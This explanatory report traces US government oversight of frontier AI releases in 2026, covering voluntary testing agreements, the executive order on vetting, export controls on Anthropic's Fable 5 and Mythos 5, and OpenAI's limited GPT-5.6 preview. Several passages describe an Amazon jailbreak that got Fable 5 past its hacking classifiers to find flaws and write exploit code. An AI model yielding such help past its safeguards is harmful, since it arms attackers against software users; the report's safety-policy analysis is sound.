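# How the US government's hold on GPT-5.6 ended in July 2026, and what followed for later AI releases

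## Federal testing of AI models up to the executive order of 2 June 2026

GPT-5.6 is a family of three AI models from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In late June 2026, shortly before the launch, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release the models first to a small group of customers whose names the government knew, and OpenAI did so. On 7 and 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide launch. A White House official replied that OpenAI had neither needed nor received permission. The models went on sale to everyone on 9 July. No federal law makes a developer wait for approval before releasing an AI model, and an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June disclaimed any such rule, but OpenAI still kept the models from most of its customers for about two weeks.

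By then federal testers had been looking at unreleased models for almost two years, always by agreement with the companies.

### The federal bodies

Most of that work fell to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include making voluntary agreements with developers, assessing foreign models, and leading unclassified tests of skills that could threaten national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. (The odd title of that page is the office's present name. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according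 to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. All through the summer it was still CAISI.)

CAISI is small, and its leadership was unsettled in spring 2026. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name. In January 2026 Congress provided up to $10 million for it to expand, but the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still judged it underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The administration dismissed its director, Collin Burns, who came from the AI company Anthropic, after a few days in the job. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him at the end of April.

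The National Security Agency (NSA) belongs to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. It gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it is the natural agency to run classified tests of AI models' hacking skill. Two White House offices make policy. The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity across the government. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president, and the executive order refers to its director by his other title, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology.

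### Voluntary agreements, 2024 to 2026

On 29 August 2024, under President Biden, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements, which were separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

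Biden's executive order of October 2023 had gone further than the agreements by requiring companies training the largest models to share certain safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The two memoranda remained in effect, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's instructions.

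On 5 May 2026 three more developers joined: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the most detail on how the testing works. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses to try. Experts from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

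In both announcements, NIST described early access to models, followed by feedback that a company might act on. It claimed no power to stop a release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for openness about testing, so the public learned little from the results. Still, by May 2026 five of the largest American developers had agreed to let the government look at their models before release, so anyone proposing a new federal scheme had to explain what it would add.

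### Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it did not plan to put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had in a few weeks found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that people choose for firewalls because of its reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering.

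Anthropic let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model for defence, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. OpenAI soon did something similar with a cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The companies thus came up with the idea of giving a dangerous model to chosen defenders first, and were doing so before any official wrote the practice into a federal document.

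Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, although the government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports that both sides were trying to keep that dispute out of the meeting.

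In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models. Officials disagreed about how strong it should be. One option was a formal government review, but some officials preferred a right to see models first without the right to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, seemed to want the stronger version. On 6 May he told Fox Business that models should go out once "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Lawyers call this kind of rule preclearance, a term that recurs in later arguments about the order.

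Mythos was only part of the reason for all of this. One source for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said a White House plan for Pentagon-led testing of models bound for government use was already under way before Mythos appeared. Polls were also turning against AI in an election year. But Mythos gave the officials who wanted oversight a concrete case, and it brought in the Treasury, which had previously had little to do with testing AI.

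### The signing called off on 21 May

Trump was due to sign the order on camera with technology executives on Thursday 21 May, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

The leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The draft was already voluntary, and it already contained the sentence against licensing and preclearance that appears word for word in the signed order. Hassett's drug-approval model had been dropped before the fight began. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*,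 reported the day before the planned signing that the draft put off deciding what to do if testers found a model dangerous. That gap attracted less notice, and the signed order doesn't settle the question either.

Accounts differ on who talked Trump out of it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that three men spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning: Musk, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. Semafor, also citing unnamed people, credited all three with persuading the White House, helped by sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. PYMNTS noted that Musk publicly disputed having pressed for the reversal. Politico also gave a more trivial reason, that the top chief executives could not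 come and would have sent deputies.

Sacks's argument is the best documented. He reportedly told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme would eventually become compulsory. The first point was true, given the CAISI agreements. The third was a prediction that persisted after the draft.

A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws, work that normally belongs to NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks. The source also asked whether a 90-day federal review would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. Some in industry wanted a 14-day review instead.

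Both the industry and Trump's supporters were divided, though. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated support for voluntary vetting. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to urge him to sign.

The president signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. It differs from the leaked draft in two substantive ways, both in section 3. The 90-day period became 30 days, and agencies would now consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary instead of going directly to NIST's director. Politico called the shorter period a victory for the industry. But in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result "practically the same document" and thought that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight. Cooksey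 is right about the text, because the cut to 30 days affects companies' schedules but doesn't change the design.

### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Much of the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the defence of government networks, a clearinghouse for software flaws under the Treasury, and the prosecution of criminals who hack with AI. Section 3 covers new models.

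The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the scheme. They were to consult Wiles (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology assistant, and the Commerce Secretary (through NIST). The order does not name CAISI, the office that had completed more than 40 evaluations. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, took Wiles's inclusion as a sign that politics might outrank technical knowledge, although her acting through the cyber director weakens that concern. There was also rivalry between the agencies. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) cited sources who said by mid-June that Cairncross thought the Treasury too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross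 too slow.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests, for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". (A frontier model usually means one of the most capable models in existence when it is released.) Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was alarmingly good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but outsiders cannot know what the tests are or where the threshold is.

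The clause says the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting others in the Defense Department, the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant and the director of CISA. Read strictly, this refers to determining the threshold, which the previous sentence describes. Most readers have taken the director's authority to cover individual models too, which is how a threshold would naturally work in practice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called so much discretion a "dangerous precedent" and feared that officials could use it against companies they were quarrelling with, naming Anthropic.

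Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework by listing what "developers would be able to" do, and it gives officials no power to demand anything. Developers could ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. They could give the government access to a covered model, under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. That access would last no more than 30 days and would come "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Developers could also work with the government to select those partners, the organisations that get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that might need such tools. There is no procedure for settling disagreements over the choice of partners.

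The 30-day period ends when trusted partners receive the model, though many reports say it ends at public release. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, an Associated Press story published on the day of the signing, described vetting of AI models "for up to a month before their public release". EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* makes the same mistake, and CyberScoop had made it about the 90 days in the draft. The Congressional Research Service reads the clause correctly, as do the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. They expect a narrow release to partners after the government's period of access, "rather than immediate broad public release".

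Suppose a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 September and the government takes its full 30 days. Under the clause, the hospitals and banks get the model on 1 October, and the public gets it at some later date, which section 3 does not specify. The partner stage might last a week or half a year, so the 30 days limit only one stage, not the total delay. The common misreading, that the public could have the model on 1 October, leaves out the partner stage, which OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 most resembled.

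Under the disclaimer in clause (c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The White House relied heavily on this disclaimer. On the day of the signing, it wrote in a social media post, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeated the disclaimer but omitted the words "in this section".

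Because of those three words, clause (c) only stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme. It does not take away their powers under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. It lifted the controls within three weeks, as described in Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Section 5 also has the standard sentence that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that felt pushed into waiting for approval could not sue on the basis of clause (c).

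Commentators disagreed about how voluntary the order would be in practice. Senator Bernie Sanders took it to be voluntary and complained that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes both. CSIS expected little practical change because the big developers were already submitting models to CAISI. Levi and colleagues advised their clients that the order has no penalty for staying out, but that a company that did so might find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as a trusted partner. This is probably the most useful reading because it accounts for pressures outside the order's text. A developer that sells to federal agencies and has just seen a competitor fall under export controls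 has reasons to agree to a request even if the order does not require it to.

In June 2026, agencies had been told to create the scheme but had not finished it. On 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 went on general sale, the Congressional Research Service published an explanation of the order that listed "covered frontier model" as a term the agencies had yet to define, with a deadline of 1 August. The White House says it finished the framework by then, though it has not published it. When officials approached OpenAI in the last week of June, the deadline was more than a month away.

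## June 2026: the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Less than two weeks before they approached OpenAI, officials had used another tool, export controls, against Anthropic. These are legal limits on giving goods or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them for civilian products. Before the Anthropic case, the government had used them in AI mainly to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

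### 9 to 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for signs of hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had given the government notice of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

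On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the alarm himself. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model.

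Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. Officials say they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. Anthropic did not take the models down until after 5:21 p.m., when it received a legal order in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. On this timeline, the 90-minute deadline passed almost three hours before the letter arrived, although some later accounts tie the deadline to the letter.

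Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats a senior White House official's remark to Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side says its executives told officials that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. Both sides describe a company that thought the problem was minor and would not withdraw a product over it, but they disagree about how much the government explained.

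A second reason for the controls may have been a suspicion, reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group or how it got in. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Lutnick gave no reason for the controls in his letter.

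### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) carries Bloomberg's report. Lutnick told Anthropic that until further notice it needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Here, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement covered a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris, and it also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

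The order did not bar Americans from using either model. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and any answer to a foreign customer might have violated the order. The company therefore disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone and left its other models running.

Anthropic complied under protest. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The company agreed that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a process set out in statute, but objected to how officials had used the power and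 to the evidence.

Most of the public evidence favours Anthropic. The company later tested other models on the flaws from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

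Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. The government has published no test results to support him. The comparison with weaker models shows that these particular answers were harmless, but someone might have obtained harmful ones by pushing the same technique further. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking skill that sets Mythos apart.

### The legal theory

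Under the "deemed export" rule in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. If an American company shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in its Texas office, the law treats the design as exported to China. The letter to Anthropic relied on extending this idea to AI, so that letting a foreigner use a model counted as exporting it.

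Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Before this one, Commerce had never sent a letter that covered every foreign national.

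He cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations applies where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' hacking ability gave some factual basis for concern about that risk, but it found no precedent for turning a rule about named countries into a worldwide licence requirement.

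The harder problem is what exactly Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three possible targets:

- **The weights**, the billions of numbers that make up a model. These fit export law best, since anyone who has them can run a copy. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers.
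- **Dangerous outputs.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably covers an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool. That would justify blocking such answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.
- **Access to the running model.** Only this theory reaches every foreign customer directly, and it has the weakest support in earlier practice.

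BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that BIS did not already have that power. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, adds that under a 2016 BIS rule, potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

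Commerce's best reply might be distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so access can give away some of what is in the weights. The essay responds that an engineer can, with effort, work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before the letter was public. The later analyses, written once the cited provisions were known, are more doubtful, and they are more convincing on access, the part of the theory under which customers lost the model.

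No court decided the point. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. (Spencer Fane was its law firm.)

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered them in July at a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) covered. He said that there had been no interagency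 review and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter. He also said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI.

### The partial easing of 26 June

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. Amodei stayed in the background, which people familiar with the talks said reduced friction, and Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, met Lutnick (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

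On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that an annex to the letter listed more than 100 approved American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use the model without a licence. The licence requirement stayed for any company not on the list. A source told Reuters that many of the approved organisations already belonged to Glasswing, according to the Reuters report in Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*. In the same report, John Coleman, a lawyer at the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked".

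Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so the public version stayed offline while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back. That makes sense if officials mainly worried about who was using the model, because they could name a hundred hospitals, banks or software firms but could not vet the public.

### The end of the controls, and Anthropic's promises

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but access to Mythos 5 remained more limited. Anthropic had restored it to the approved American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government over other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, as Chatham House also noted. The company no longer needed a licence to supply them. Part of the restriction was Anthropic's own policy, since it had limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners from the launch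 and aimed to open it more broadly later. But it was now settling the list of users with officials. It also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to "a small set of vetted organizations", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The one technical change Anthropic has described in detail is a new classifier. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI, which Kessler credited with assessing risk, thought well even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

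Anthropic made commitments beyond the fix. Lutnick's 30 June letter, seen by Reuters and summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), listed three: Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more specific. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It will also assign staff to help them and set aside computing power for government testing and research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Severity would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone could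 turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Although Trump had signed an order disclaiming preclearance four weeks earlier, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*).

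### An order and a request

An administration official told Axios in mid-June that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration first. The next big release from a rival was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which began a limited preview on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter.

Anthropic and OpenAI were in different legal positions. Anthropic was under a signed order that cited a statute and a regulation, required a licence and threatened penalties. OpenAI said only that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It could decline a request without breaking the law, although Kessler later reminded developers that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary route. A customer could also challenge the order in court, as Legion did, but a judge has much less to review when a company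 chooses to follow a request. Yet the request covered more people in one respect. Export law applies to foreign persons, so Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving any American whose status it could confirm, while OpenAI's preview shut out most Americans too.

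## 24 to 26 June 2026: the request to OpenAI and the limited preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to federal officials for about a month before the public heard of any request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, previewed the model at White House meetings in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 21 April, the company had also demonstrated an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in Washington to officials from across the government, most of whom did day-to-day cyber work (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*). A source told Axios that OpenAI was working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release before Commerce acted against Anthropic on 12 June. The export controls therefore did not prompt OpenAI's talks with the administration, though they probably changed what it could expect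 from them.

### Wednesday to Friday

On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told employees at a question-and-answer session that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for the limit. Two people familiar with the session described it to The Information, the technology news site that broke the story. One of them said Altman had called the limited release the best path to releasing the model widely as soon as possible.

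He also talked to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that day. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Tom's Hardware, also citing unnamed sources, reports that Lutnick called to warn Altman against a public release without the agencies' prior approval, although OpenAI had already agreed to the delay. Both accounts could easily describe the same phone call. In either account, a cabinet secretary expected agencies to approve a model before its public launch, three weeks after the president had signed an order disclaiming any such requirement.

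On Thursday, Altman described the arrangement in a memo to staff. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. The Information published its story the same day, and Axios then confirmed the request with its own source.

OpenAI announced the preview on Friday 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it was starting with a small group "at their request", meaning the US government's. Until then, most of the detail had rested on Altman's remarks to staff and on unnamed sources, as The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* cautioned. The announcement put the request on the record but did not name the offices that made it or explain their reasons, so the evidence on those points still comes from unnamed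 sources. A White House official told CNN only that the administration was working with AI companies "to develop shared approaches for addressing the challenges of scaling this technology".

### The offices that asked, and their reasons

The Information and Axios' source both said the request came from two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The heads of these offices had only a consulting role in the executive order's testing scheme. That scheme was still unfinished when the offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch, so the request looks like a stopgap.

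Anthropic's orders, by contrast, had come from the Commerce Department. A CNN report carried by Hiru News described confusion among AI companies about who was directing policy. OpenAI had good reason to be confused, because two White House offices had asked it for a limited launch and the Commerce Secretary wanted to know that other agencies had also signed off.

The stated reason was security. Axios' source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that models "of that caliber" now got this treatment. The source denied that officials were becoming stricter in general. CNN's source said OpenAI and the administration both regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos. If so, OpenAI accepted the factual basis for the request. Its announcement also suggests this, describing GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, as "competitive with Mythos Preview" on one hacking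 benchmark.

A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them, and a general release gives it to both groups at once. A staggered release gives some defenders a head start and gives testers time to try the safeguards before the public gets access. Axios' source said officials wanted to be sure those safeguards were adequate. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* describes the broader aim as finding threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the tools spread. Roytburg and Nolan reported in Fortune (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026) that officials also wanted to keep the capabilities away from criminals and hostile states.

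Recent experience supported the officials' position. Amazon had reported its jailbreak of Fable 5 two days after that model went on public sale, and the government's response left every customer without the product. Whatever one thinks of the evidence in that case, looking for such problems is much less disruptive while 20 organisations have a model than after the public has built its work around it. Withdrawing a model after release also doesn't undo any exploits that people have already written with it.

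ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes a podcast in which David Sacks, who had argued against federal review, blamed Anthropic's Dario Amodei for alarming Washington in April, when Amodei "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". But Sacks conceded that "there was some truth to it", because the model did have advanced cyber capabilities.

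The request also fit an official's warning in mid-June that future models at Mythos' level would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6 was the next such model. OpenAI had much better relations with the White House than Anthropic did, so the request weakens the suspicion, common after 12 June, that officials had singled out Anthropic simply because they disliked it.

The case is weaker on scope, because OpenAI held back all three models, including Luna, the cheapest, while the public comparisons with Mythos concern Sol. A possible justification is that OpenAI treated all three as High in cyber capability in its safety report on the preview, one step below its top rating of Critical. But no official has publicly made that argument or said what test result would have been good enough to end the preview.

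### How a customer got access

About 20 organisations had access to the models at the start. The newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not name them or disclose what kinds of organisation they were. This makes it hard to compare the preview with the partner stage in the executive order, which is meant for defenders of critical infrastructure. The 20 could have been power companies and hospitals, or OpenAI's largest software customers.

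On Friday, OpenAI executives told reporters that the company had sent the government a list of names and received feedback on it. They told WIRED that they could not share details of how the White House was approving customers (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

OpenAI described this process differently to its staff and to the public. Altman told staff in the memo that the government was "approving" each customer, while OpenAI publicly announced that it had chosen partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Under the public description, OpenAI could give a customer access once it had told officials, whereas under the memo's description it had to wait for their approval.

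Altman's memo is a better guide to the government's role than OpenAI's public statement. He wrote it for the people who had to run the launch, and he repeated the substance publicly on Friday when he complained on X about "the government picking the customers". The executives also spoke of feedback, which implies that the government was not merely notified. OpenAI's statement accurately said that the company had shared the names, but it didn't say that officials could object to them.

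OpenAI drew up the list of customers and officials reacted to it, so "picking" overstates the government's part, as does Tom's Hardware's description of customers "handpicked by the U.S. government". None of the reporting from that week describes a customer whom officials turned down. No one has identified any legal force behind their approval either. If officials had objected to the bank, OpenAI could have served it anyway and accepted the political consequences.

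Partners used the models through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build software on its models, and through Codex, its coding tool. The models were not available to ChatGPT users at first. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the models were also available through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

All the first partners were based in the United States, but their employees overseas could use the models too, as the AFP story in eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) explains. Lutnick gave Anthropic similar terms that same Friday when he let approved American institutions share Mythos 5 with their foreign staff. His list, however, had more than 100 institutions on it. For one week at least, the company under a legal order could offer its most powerful model to about five times as many organisations as the company that had agreed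 to a request. (Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, was still offline, so it was hardly better off overall.)

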